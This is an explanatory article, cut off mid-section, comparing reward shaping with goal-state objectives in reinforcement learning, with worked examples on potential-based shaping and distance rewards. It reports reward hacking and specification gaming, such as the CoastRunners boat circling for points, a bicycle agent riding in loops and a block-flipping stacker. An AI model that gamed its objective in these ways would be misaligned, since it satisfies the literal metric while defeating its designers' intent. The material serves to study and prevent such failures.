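# Reward shaping versus goal states: how the choice of objective leads learning agents to unintended solutions

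## Two ways to tell a learning agent its task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it gradually learns behaviour that earns more reward. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Atari games, beat the best human players of Go and steer robot arms. Before training can start, someone has to turn the task into a signal the agent can learn from. The rules of Go supply this signal, since a game ends in a win or a loss, but for a task in a kitchen or a factory the designer has to create one.

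Designers can tell a learning agent its task in two broad ways. They can write rewards for progress by hand, which researchers call reward shaping, or they can show the agent what the world looks like once the task is done. Some researchers hold that shaping steers agents toward solutions nobody intended, or toward worse ones than the agent would have found by itself, and that showing the finished result avoids these problems. Some parts of this argument could be true even if others are false.

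### A lid, a box and some vocabulary

One example task is for a robot arm to put the lid on an open box, starting with the lid beside the box on the table. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) trained a simulated arm on this task in *A Single Goal is All You Need*.

The state describes the situation at one moment, including the angles of the arm's joints, the positions of the lid and box, and the distance between the fingers. It should cover everything that affects what happens next. An action is a small command to the motors, such as moving the gripper a centimetre to the left. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. In current work it is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's numbers. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position to success or a time limit.

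After each action the agent receives a reward $r$, which may be zero or negative. The learning algorithm does not maximise the next reward; it maximises the return, the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) used $\gamma = 0.98$ for its robot tasks. At that value, a reward of 1 counts as 0.36 now if it is fifty steps away and 0.13 if it is a hundred steps away, so succeeding sooner gives a higher return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

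The intended task is what the designer wants done, whether or not any formula captures it. Here, the designer wants a closed box and presumably an undamaged lid. The training objective is the quantity that the learning algorithm maximises, and it alone shapes what the agent learns.

### Three statements of one task

The simplest way to state the task is to give a reward of 1 on the step when the lid comes to rest on the box and 0 on every other step, which researchers call a sparse reward. Another common version subtracts 1 point for every step until the agent succeeds. Both favour finishing early, but neither shows the agent how to finish. Until the first success, every failed attempt earns the same reward, whether the arm nearly placed the lid or moved aimlessly. In a review of the field, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) counts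 sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning.

The designer can also reward progress before the task is finished. The arm might receive a small reward for moving toward the lid, a larger one for gripping it, and a still larger one for lifting it, with a small penalty for every centimetre between the lid and its place on the box. Each of these additions is a shaping reward, and a reward that arrives at most steps is a dense reward. The resulting formulas quickly become complicated. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite an earlier project on stacking one brick on another, which used five terms that needed careful weighting. Such a formula contains both a definition of the task and the designer's ideas about how to do it.

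For the third statement the designer closes the box by hand, records the state of the world (or a camera image of it) and hands that record to the agent. This is a goal state. A policy that takes the goal as an input, along with the current state, is a goal-conditioned policy, and several algorithms exist for learning one. Liu and colleagues write the training objective as the discounted share of time that the policy $\pi$ spends in the goal state $s^*$:

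$$\rho^{\pi}(s^*) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, p^{\pi}_t(s_t = s^*)$$

Here $p^{\pi}_t(s_t = s^*)$ is the probability that the world is in the goal state at step $t$. When states are discrete, maximising this quantity amounts to maximising the return from a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. Real positions vary continuously, so the arm will never hit the recorded state exactly, and a probability density replaces the probability. Mathematically, then, a goal state is a sparse reward, but the designer no longer has to write a formula or decide how close to the goal counts as success.

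A single record of a goal state is narrow because it fixes the position of everything in view. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) instead let the user supply a set of success examples, such as the lid on the box with the box at different angles and the arm in different positions. Unlike demonstrations that a robot might imitate, these examples don't record how anyone got the lid on, so a person with two hands can make them for a robot with one arm.

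### Four ways to end up with a poor solution

An agent trained on any of these statements can disappoint its designer, for four quite different reasons.

The best policy under the training objective may differ from the intended one. Suppose the designer gives 1 point for placing the lid, which ends the episode, and 0.1 points for every step that the arm holds the lid just above the box. With $\gamma = 0.98$ and no time limit, holding the lid there forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.98) = 5 points, so the optimal policy is to hover. Raising the reward for placement above 5 points would fix this, but the threshold rises to 10 if $\gamma$ is changed to 0.99. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. One of its examples is a boat in a racing game that kept circling to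 hit the same reward-bearing blocks instead of finishing the race.

Because learning proceeds by small adjustments, a policy can also get stuck in a local optimum, where no small adjustment improves it although a better policy exists. Suppose the reward rises as the lid gets closer to its place on the box. The arm soon learns to push the lid along the table until it hits the box, which earns a fair amount of reward. To earn more, it would have to back off, grip the lid and lift it, but early attempts at this mostly knock the lid away and lose reward. The objective is fine here, in that a lid on the box would still score highest. Andrychowicz and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded closeness to a target. In some runs the arm learned to leave the box alone, and they suspect that penalties for clumsy pushes had discouraged it from exploring.

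An agent that explores at random and waits for a sparse reward may never succeed, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Liu and colleagues ran a random policy on the lid task for 600,000 episodes, and the lid never landed on the box. Andrychowicz and colleagues give a clearer example, in which the agent faces a row of $n$ switches, flips one with each action, and loses a point per step until the row matches a target pattern. Forty switches have about a trillion patterns, and a standard algorithm of the time, without further help, managed no more than thirteen switches. They argue that more curiosity would not help because the space is too large to search.

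The specification may fit several tasks, and the agent may learn the wrong one. If the box stays in the same spot throughout training, "put the lid on the box" and "carry the lid to that spot" earn identical returns. The two tasks require different behavior only if someone moves the box.

As a rough test to separate these cases, the designer can program the intended behaviour by hand, run it, and compare its return under the training objective with the agent's. If the agent scores higher, the objective is wrong, and more training or a better algorithm will tend to make the problem worse. If the agent scores lower, it is stuck at a local optimum or has never found a success, and better exploration might help. If the scores are equal, the training signal doesn't distinguish the intended task from the one the agent learned, and the designer needs more varied examples or situations.

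### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the case for goal states over shaping runs as follows.

1. Hand-written shaping often makes unintended behaviour the best behaviour, or the easiest to learn.
2. A goal state adds no such guidance and so no such bias.
3. Agents can learn from goals alone.
4. Goal states or success examples capture the intended task.

If all four hold, a designer who cares about the intended task has good reason to show the agent the finished state and let it work out how to get there.

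The word "often" is important in premise 1 because a well-known theorem, which Bahrpeyma reviews, guarantees that one family of shaping rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged. These rewards are built from the step-to-step change in a "potential", a fixed number assigned to each state. Shaping in itself therefore cannot be the problem. The premise has to be about the shaping that people write in practice, and about local optima, since an agent may not find the best policy even when the theorem applies.

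A goal state is equivalent to a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Premise 2 therefore looks obvious, because a reward that is flat everywhere else can't mislead the agent on the way. But the equivalence only describes the objective, and the agent still has to learn how to reach it. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed the algorithm behind the lid experiment and concluded that the agent maximises an implicit reward, which is the similarity between a state and the goal in the agent's own learned representations. So the agent does have some guidance, but it comes from the learning process rather than from a human, which may or may not be enough to make it harmless.

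If premise 3 were false, following the argument would replace an agent that does the wrong thing with one that does very little. The 600,000 unsuccessful episodes show how much the argument depends on this premise. It is an empirical claim about algorithms, and how well the evidence supports it has changed since 2017.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook because a picture of the finished job seems unambiguous. In another case from Krakovna and colleagues, a designer wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the red block over. The designer had rewarded a final outcome but specified it wrongly. A photograph of the stacked blocks would have ruled out the flip, but pictures can also leave the task underspecified. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that success examples, even together with a record of how the world behaves, are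 not enough to determine how likely each state is to count as success. That likelihood depends on how often the user visited the state, so every method has to make an assumption about that frequency.

### Who makes the argument, and who defends shaping

"Hindsight Experience Replay", by Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI, makes an early case against reward shaping. It argues that shaping requires both expertise in reinforcement learning and knowledge of the particular task, and that it doesn't help when nobody knows what good behaviour would look like. The paper also argues that a shaped reward is often a compromise on what the designer cares about, which is whether the task succeeded.

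Benjamin Eysenbach of Princeton University and his co-authors have argued most strongly for giving agents only a goal. Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, warn designers not to "pigeonhole agents into known solutions" with dense rewards; an agent with only a goal is free to find strategies the designer never thought of. Their objection is to inferior solutions as much as unintended ones, so it applies even when a shaping formula works as its designer hoped. Others have since taken up the argument, including Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*. They blame dense rewards for "specification bias and reward hacking", and report that their goal-only method matched or beat a standard algorithm with hand-written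 dense rewards on 12 of 18 tasks.

Defenders of shaping reply that it reduces how much an agent has to explore. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that even the best general-purpose exploration has to visit every state at least once in the worst case. A designer who knows roughly where the goal lies can spare the agent most of that exploration. In their example, the agent is in the middle of a maze, and a good shaping term removes the half that does not contain the exit. They prove that good enough shaping reduces the experience an agent needs, while the agent still approaches optimal performance in the long run.

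The defenders' guarantees come with conditions. Gupta and colleagues concede that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly write rewards that may be biased, and *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) adds that constructing a potential requires knowledge of the specific problem. On some practical tasks, however, shaping has sped up learning with little sign of harm. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of the classic task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, learning without shaping was much slower on average, and the best resulting policies swung the pole up about as well but balanced it slightly less steadily. The agent in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which had to bring a crystal into a target orientation, also learned faster with dense rewards, but reached the same performance without them by the end of training. In both studies the unshaped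 agent found successes to learn from, so neither result applies to a task like the lid and the box, where random exploration finds none.

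## Shaping rewards that change which behaviour is best

Shaping did little harm to the pole-balancing and crystal-turning agents. As evidence that it can do serious harm, researchers still usually cite two older experiments, one with a simulated bicycle and one with a boat in a video game. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes the boat among its early examples. The bicycle and boat agents both ended up going in circles, but probably for different reasons.

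### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, set their agent two tasks. The first was to keep a simulated bicycle upright. At each step the agent received the tilt of the bicycle, the angle of the handlebars and how fast both were changing, and it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. A fall gave a reward of −1 and every other step gave 0. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), reports that the agent learned to balance from this reward alone. In one run the longest of the first 151 rides covered seven metres. On average, the agent fell about 500 times before it could ride for 1,000 seconds. It fell constantly at first, so it had penalties to learn from straight away.

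The second task was to ride to a target a kilometre away, which a beginner will almost never reach by accident, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a shaping reward for riding toward it. One version did not penalise riding away, and the agent rode in circles. They later solved the task, still with shaping, but retellings often omit this and change other details. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) states that the bicycle could obtain infinite reward by circling, which is impossible with a discount factor below 1. In some teaching notes, the circling is attributed to a bonus for staying upright, but the balancing task Randløv describes in *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* has no such bonus.

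A bicycle riding in circles approaches a distant target for half of each lap and retreats for the other half. If only the approach is rewarded, every lap earns a net reward. But a bicycle heading straight for the target approaches it at every step and covers about three times as much rewarded distance in the same time, so circling can earn more in total only after the direct rider has arrived and stopped earning. In the balancing task, the bicycle moved at 2.8 metres per second and Randløv used a γ of 0.99. At that speed a kilometre takes about six minutes, and with that γ, rewards that far off keep less than 3% of their value, even if each step lasts a full second. So if the shaping reward was roughly proportional to the ground gained, riding straight was probably worth more than circling for an agent that could do it. The shaping reward seems to have made circling rewarding enough to keep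 an agent doing it while it was still learning to steer and balance at once.

With the boat, the unintended behaviour was the best one under the training objective, so better training could only have made the agent more skilled at it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the route. The game does not directly reward progress around the course, but OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit, and it kept turning in a large circle, timed to hit them as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course in the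 normal way.

OpenAI did not write a shaping reward for this game because the game came with a score. The game's makers presumably placed the targets to draw human players along the route, and human players already know that they are in a race. The agent had only the score, so hitting targets was its whole task. OpenAI proposed training agents to imitate human players, having people evaluate the agent's attempts, or inferring a more sensible reward from many similar games, but warned that these remedies might have faults of their own.

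In another well-known case, which Forbes and colleagues trace to a 1999 paper, a soccer robot that earned a reward for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. In all three cases, the agent could repeatedly collect a reward for progress without making any progress overall.

### A bonus that makes finishing a mistake

The smallest task with this fault has three states, called far, near and goal. The agent starts at far, has to move at every step, and can enter the goal only from near. Entering the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Without shaping, the direct route has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and moving back and forth between far and near forever has a return of 0.

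Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each step from far to near and charges nothing for stepping back. The direct route now returns 3 + 9 = 12. Going back and forth earns 3 points on every second step, so it returns

$$3 + 0.81 \times 3 + 0.81^2 \times 3 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-0.81} \approx 15.8$$

The best policy is never to finish, because at near the agent can either finish for 10 points or step back for future rewards worth 0.9 × 15.8 = 14.2. At γ = 0.9, any bonus above about 2.1 has this effect. The threshold depends on γ, as it did for the arm that hovered over the box, and drops to about 0.2 at γ = 0.99.

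A 3-point penalty for each step back almost solves the problem. The agent still gains 0.3 points per lap, because the penalty comes one step after the bonus and is discounted to 2.7. To remove this gain, the designer must also reduce the bonus to 2.7.

Potentials do this automatically. Each step adds γ times the potential of the new state, minus the potential of the old one, to the agent's reward. If far and the goal have a potential of 0 and near has a potential of 3, moving from far to near adds 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7, and moving back adds 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3, so a lap nets 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0. On the direct route, the agent gets 2.7 for the first step and 10 − 3 = 7 for the second, for a total of 2.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 9.

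| Shaping reward | Straight to the goal | Back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| 3 for each step from far to near | 12 | 15.8 |
| Potentials 0, 3 and 0 | 9 | 0 |

The shaping reward gives the agent 2.7 points for getting close, then takes away 3 points one step later, whether the agent finishes or retreats. The 3 points it loses on succeeding therefore offset the reward it received early.

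### The theorem of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number to each state. If the designer adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$, the set of optimal policies stays the same.

The proof is short. Suppose the agent passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on. With their discounts, the shaping rewards add up to

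$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots$$

The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the second, $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ cancels in the same way, and so on. After $T$ steps, only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains. If the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero as $T$ grows, leaving a total shaping reward of $-\Phi(s_0)$.

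The agent doesn't control where it starts, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, and whichever policy was best before is still best. The same holds from any later state, where the shift is $-\Phi(s)$ whatever action the agent takes next. In the example, an agent that started in the state near would get 3 points less whatever it did, with 7 instead of 10 for finishing and −3 instead of 0 for going back and forth.

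In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues show that some well-known bugs in reward shaping come from rewards that are not potential-based. They also prove that the potential-based form is necessary to guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, unless the designer assumes something more about the task. This means that for each shaping reward of another form, there is some environment in which it changes which policy is best, though it may do no harm in the designer's own environment.

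In the three-state task, a bonus of 1 for each step from far to near, with no penalty for stepping back, does not have the required form. Finishing is still the best choice at near, because it gives a reward of 10 and stepping back is worth only 4.7. If the goal gave 4 instead of 10, the same bonus would keep the agent stepping back and forth forever. A designer who knows that the goal gives 10 can use the bonus safely, but the theorem does not assume such knowledge.

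### Where the guarantee stops

When an episode ends after $N$ steps, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remains in the return, and the agent can influence where and when the episode ends. Suppose the agent can also move from the "near" state into a pit, which ends the episode and gives no reward. If the designer gives the pit a potential of 12, perhaps because it lies right beside the goal, falling in returns 0.81 × 12 = 9.7 points, more than the 9 points for reaching the goal. Forbes and colleagues credit the fix to a 2017 paper by Grześ, which sets the potential to zero at the last step however the episode ends. Designers often stop training episodes at a time limit, and without this fix an agent could gain from being in a state with high potential when time runs out.

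By the same rule, the designer of the one-way bonus left out a reward for entering the goal. Potentials of −15.8 for far and −14.2 for near exactly reproduce the bonus on moves between them, with 3 points for stepping forward and 0 for stepping back. But with a potential of zero at the goal, the formula also requires a reward of 14.2 points for entering the goal, to make up for the bonuses the agent gives up by finishing. If this reward is added, the direct route returns 24.8 and going back and forth returns 15.8, so the difference is 9 again.

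The theorem also guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward. In CoastRunners that reward was the score, so circling in the lagoon would have remained the better policy under any potential-based addition. The designer would have had to replace the score with a reward for finishing. The boat's position along the course could then have served as a potential, so that a lap of the lagoon earned nothing. The reward that led the agent to flip the red block in the stacking task had the same kind of fault.

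The theorem does not address how fast or how reliably an agent learns. A potential of zero everywhere satisfies it but has no effect. A potential that is highest in a dead end also satisfies it, although an agent with that potential will tend to head for the dead end first and will need time to unlearn the habit. Forbes and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Wiewiora, who showed that potential-based shaping is equivalent to a particular choice of the learner's initial parameters. Shaping therefore gives the agent a starting guess about which states are promising, and a bad guess can add a lot of training even if the agent eventually corrects it.

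The best potential would be the value function, which gives the return that an optimal policy would earn from each state. Ng and colleagues suggest using it when it is known. In the three-state task, these values are 9 for far, 10 for near and 0 for the finished episode. With them as potentials, stepping from far to near earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 points, entering the goal earns 10 − 10 = 0, and stepping back from near earns 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. Every correct move then earns 0 and the only mistake immediately loses points, so the agent would not need to look more than one step ahead.

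But someone who already has the value function has practically solved the task. In practice, designers have to approximate it, and Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from distances and from lists of subgoals. How much such a potential helps depends on how closely the designer's idea of progress matches the true value of each state. The guarantee's main attraction is that it holds even if the match is poor, but a poor match may make the shaping useless or even harmful.

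### Bonuses that depend on history

The 1999 theorem covers potentials that depend only on the state. Later work extended it to potentials that also change with time, and to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Many shaping rewards now in use fall outside both the theorem and these extensions. When a task gives rewards rarely, researchers often reward the agent for exploring, such as for visiting places it has seldom seen or reaching situations that a learned model predicts badly. They call such rewards intrinsic motivation. The agent may get a large bonus for its first visit to a room and almost none for its fiftieth, so the bonus depends on the agent's whole history.

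These bonuses can also change which behaviour is best. Forbes and colleagues recall an experiment in which an agent with a bonus for unpredictable situations became "addicted" to a screen of flashing random images. The agent could never learn to predict the next image, so the bonus never ran out.

The usual remedy is to shrink the bonus until the bad behaviour goes away, but this weakens its benefits and doesn't guarantee that the optimal policies are preserved. Fading the bonus to zero over the course of training preserves them, but leaves the agent without help for part of that time. Even specialists have made mistakes here. A 2015 method was meant to turn arbitrary rewards into potential-based ones, but seven years later Behboudian and colleagues proved that its guarantee held only for the first action of each episode.

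Forbes and colleagues propose a method they call potential-based intrinsic motivation. The agent receives its exploration bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when the method takes them all back. If $F_n$ is the bonus at step $n$ of an episode with $N$ steps, numbered from 0, the final bonus becomes

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n+1-N} F_n$$

The powers of $\gamma$ scale up the earlier bonuses to offset discounting. In a three-step episode with $\gamma$ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1 and then 2, the penalty at the last step is 1/0.81 + 2/0.9 ≈ 3.46 points. Discounted to the start, this is 2.8 points, which equals the discounted total of the two bonuses.

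The proof requires that no bonus depend on the agent's future actions. Most exploration bonuses meet this condition. The main exception is empowerment, which rewards states according to how much the agent's future actions can affect what happens.

Although each episode's bonuses now add up to zero, they still encourage the agent to explore early in training. The deduction comes at the end of the episode, far from the steps that earned the bonuses, so the agent takes a while to learn that exploring earns it no net bonus. The benefit therefore comes before the agent has finished learning, which is when the guarantee begins to apply.

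The delay also has drawbacks. Forbes and colleagues point out that the agent may at first learn that states late in an episode are bad, because the large deduction always falls there, and this discourages the exploration that the bonus was meant to encourage. They correct this by subtracting the running average of past bonuses, so that the expected bonus at each step is zero. Long episodes could also be a problem. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the method multiplies the first bonus by about 23,000 before deducting it, and numbers that large are likely to disrupt many learning algorithms.

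A more general version, called generalized reward matching, lets the designer choose when to deduct each bonus, as long as the method deducts it exactly once and not before the agent receives it. Deducting each bonus immediately cancels the shaping, and deducting them all at the last step gives the original method. Forbes and colleagues prove that the general version covers every potential-based shaping reward.

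They tested both on two small grid worlds. In DoorKey the agent has to find a key and unlock a door to reach the goal, and in Cliff Walking the shortest route runs along the edge of a drop. The converted bonuses kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and in some cases sped up training. Some of the general versions did better than both the unconverted bonus and the version that waits until the end. These results are encouraging, but results from such small grid worlds are weak evidence of how the methods would work on a robot arm or in a long video game.

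### How much of premise 1 survives

CoastRunners shows that a plausible reward for progress can make unintended behaviour the best behaviour, which is the first half of premise 1. The bicycle probably shows the second half, that shaping can make such behaviour the easiest to learn. Neither case shows how often this happens. People retell these cases because the agents failed so strikingly, and nobody keeps a comparable list of shaping rewards that worked. Forbes and colleagues count the agents that learned the video game Dota 2 among the successes of shaping. Jeon, Heim and colleagues write in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that good shaping can make learning much faster, but that naive rewards can conflict with the desired behaviour, and that designing and tuning rewards is often the main difficulty.

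In the most notorious failures, the agent can earn a positive total reward by following a loop back to the state where it started, so it may prefer the loop to the task. Examples are a lap of the lagoon, a circular bicycle ride with no penalty for riding away from the goal, and stepping back and forth for 3 points each time. A designer can check for such loops on paper when there are only a handful of states, but the check is much harder for a robot with dozens of joints, where nobody can list all the loops. Designers who start from a potential don't need this check because, leaving discounting aside, potential-based shaping adds up to zero over any route that returns to its starting state.

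Some extra reward terms should change which behaviour is best. A penalty for jerky movements, for example, adds up to a loss over every loop that contains them, and the designer intends this because smooth movement is part of the task. Such a term belongs in the statement of the task, with a weight that reflects how much the designer cares about it. Problems arise when the designer adds a term only as a hint, but it permanently changes which behaviour is best.

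So the first half of premise 1 counts only against careless shaping, though that may well be most shaping, since practitioners rarely use potentials. The second half is harder to answer, because potentials don't remove local optima. The arm that pushes the lid against the side of the box could stay stuck there under a potential-based reward too.

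## Why rewarding closeness to the goal can fail

A designer who wants to reward progress but has no particular plan for how the robot should move will usually start with a reward based on distance to the goal. The Farama Foundation, which maintains a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, offers its reaching task in two versions. The default version has a sparse reward and counts the task as achieved when the gripper is within 5 centimetres of the target. In the dense version, the reward at every step is minus the straight-line distance to the target. Testing for success already requires measuring this distance, so the dense version requires no extra knowledge of the task.

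This reward can rank a policy that stops short of the target above one that reaches it, although it also seems to prevent the loops that caught the boat, since the agent loses points for every step it spends away from the target. Even when a distance reward ranks policies correctly, the agent can get stuck on a worse policy before it learns the best one.

### When stopping short scores higher

Suppose an agent stands 4 metres from its goal with a wall in between. Policy A walks round the wall, so its distance from the goal goes from 4 to 6 to 3 and then stays at 0. Policy B walks up to the wall and stays there, so its distance goes from 4 to 2 and never changes again. Control engineers commonly charge half the square of the distance at each step. With γ = 0.9, the two policies cost

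$$A:\ \tfrac12\left(4^2 + 0.9\times 6^2 + 0.81\times 3^2\right) \approx 27.8$$

$$B:\ \tfrac12\left(4^2 + 0.9\times 2^2 + 0.81\times 2^2 + \dots\right) = 26$$

The lower cost wins, so the best of the two is the policy that never arrives.

More than half of A's cost comes from the single step at distance 6. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015), which describes PILCO, a method for learning control from very little data, avoids squared distances partly because they give the most weight to the largest deviation along the path. The result also depends on the discount factor, γ. B adds 2 points of cost at every step forever, but at γ = 0.9 costs in the distant future hardly count. Above a γ of about 0.91, A has the lower total cost, and at 0.99 A's total is about 30 and B's is 206. But a larger γ does not fix the problem for longer detours. If the walk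 round the wall took a dozen steps at distance 6, B would have the lower total even at 0.99.

If we replace the squared distance with a bell-shaped reward, $\exp(-x^2/2)$, where $x$ is the distance, the reward is 1 at the goal, 0.14 at a distance of 2 and almost zero at 4 or beyond. A now loses only time by taking its detour.

| Quantity, with γ = 0.9 | Policy A (arrives) | Policy B (stops short) | Better policy |
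|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost, half the squared distance | 27.8 | 26 | B |
| Total reward, bell-shaped | 7.3 | 1.2 | A |

### An inequality between the two objectives

Lawrence and Mesbah (2025), in *Why Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Works*, a preprint from two chemical engineers at Berkeley, offer a general account of this difference. Let $p_t$ be the probability density that the agent's next state is exactly the goal, given its state and action at step $t$. They prove that for any policy,

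$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \log p_t\Big] \;\le\; \log\Big((1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t p_t\Big]\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over everything that might happen. The right-hand side is the logarithm of the goal-state objective, the discounted share of time that the agent spends at the goal. The left-hand side corresponds to the classical objective, because if the noise in the agent's movements follows a bell curve, $\log p_t$ is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance.

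In the proof, the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ are positive and add up to 1, so each sum is a weighted average over time. Because the logarithm curves downward, the average of the logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, by Jensen's inequality. Lawrence and Mesbah apply this inequality once to the steps of a single trajectory and again to the average over trajectories. The two sides are equal only if $p_t$ never changes, so the objectives are interchangeable almost only for an agent already hovering around its goal.

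With the bell-shaped reward used as $p_t$, policy A scores −2.78 on the left side of the inequality and −0.31 on the right, while policy B scores −2.60 and −2.11. The inequality holds for both policies, but B scores higher on the left and A scores higher on the right. This happens because A's worst steps are worse than B's and its best steps are better. The average of logarithms, on the left, depends heavily on the worst steps, since the logarithm of a number near zero is very negative, while the logarithm of the average, on the right, depends mostly on the best steps.

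The theorem guarantees that a policy with a low squared-distance cost does at least reasonably well on the goal objective, so someone who can solve the classical problem loses little by starting there. It does not guarantee the converse, and a policy like A can be excellent at reaching the goal yet have a mediocre squared-distance cost.

Lawrence and Mesbah derive that in a linear system with bell-curve noise, the best goal-oriented policy is strictly better than any linear-quadratic regulator, the textbook controller for squared costs. But "better" here is measured by the goal objective, and the regulator is better when measured by squared cost, so the comparison doesn't show which objective a designer should want. An engineer running a chemical reactor may have good reasons to prefer the squared cost, because large deviations can be dangerous. Under the bell-shaped reward, a detour to a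 distance of 600 from the goal is no worse than a detour to 6 if it takes the same time.

### The double pendulum

Lawrence and Mesbah's experiments show more than the theorem does, because they compare what happens when a program tries to optimise each objective. In one experiment, the program had to swing up a double pendulum, which has two links joined end to end, and hold it upright. They gave the program a complete and exact model of the pendulum, so it didn't have to learn how the pendulum behaves, and trained a neural network over 75 time steps. They tried each objective with two procedures for adjusting the network's numbers, the standard optimiser Adam and a more elaborate one called SOAP.

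With the squared cost, Adam failed to stabilise the pendulum and SOAP stabilised it briefly. With the bell-shaped reward, Adam came close for moments at a time and SOAP held the pendulum up consistently. These better results count in favour of the bell-shaped reward, because the aim is a balanced pendulum whichever formula is used. But the results consist of one plotted trajectory for each of the four combinations of optimiser and objective, and Lawrence and Mesbah caution that the policies may not hold the pendulum up indefinitely.

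In Lawrence and Mesbah's other experiment, the agent had to bring a chemical concentration in a simulated reactor to a target value although some properties of the reaction were uncertain. They trained six agents, three with each kind of reward, and tested each on 1,000 episodes. The goal-oriented agents did better when they had to cope with unknown reaction properties during training, while the agents with the squared cost performed about the same however they had trained. Lawrence and Mesbah measured performance as time near the goal, using a bell-shaped function of the error. They therefore again judged both kinds of agent by a score close to the reward that only the goal-oriented agents had trained on.

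These results are also hard to use against shaping, because the bell-shaped reward itself rewards closeness. PILCO uses the same curve, turned upside down, and *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* presents it as a pure penalty on distance. In the double-pendulum test, a pendulum hanging down earns about 0.02 per step and one with a single link upright earns 0.14, so the program receives some guidance all the way up. Lawrence and Mesbah compared two dense rewards of different shapes, and the one that flattens out far from the goal did better.

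The designer also has to choose how wide the bell is. In the example with the wall, a bell ten times as wide gives B the higher score again, 9.745 to 9.739, because a wide bell is nearly the same as a squared cost over the relevant distances. A very narrow bell is flat almost everywhere, so the reward is sparse again. Lawrence and Mesbah say the agent has to plan far enough ahead to "see" the goal.

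PILCO handles the flat part of the reward by using a model that estimates how uncertain its predictions are. When every predicted outcome is far from the target, the method favors the more uncertain ones, since they have some chance of landing close. This makes it explore without a separate exploration bonus. Near the target it favors more certain outcomes, because an uncertain one might land farther away. In about 95% of runs it learned to swing up a simulated pole on a cart after 15 to 20 seconds of experience. A reward for closeness can evidently work very well when the task and the learner are suited to it.

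### A correct objective with a trap in it

One way to stop charging the agent for its detours is to measure the distance only once, when the episode ends. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, studied this version. The agent gets 1 if it ends within a small tolerance $\delta$ of the goal, and otherwise minus its final distance:

$$\tilde r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(s_T, g) \le \delta \\ -d(s_T, g) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

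Here $s_T$ is the final state, $g$ is the goal and $d$ is the distance between them. Policy A now scores higher than B, and no final state scores higher than the goal.

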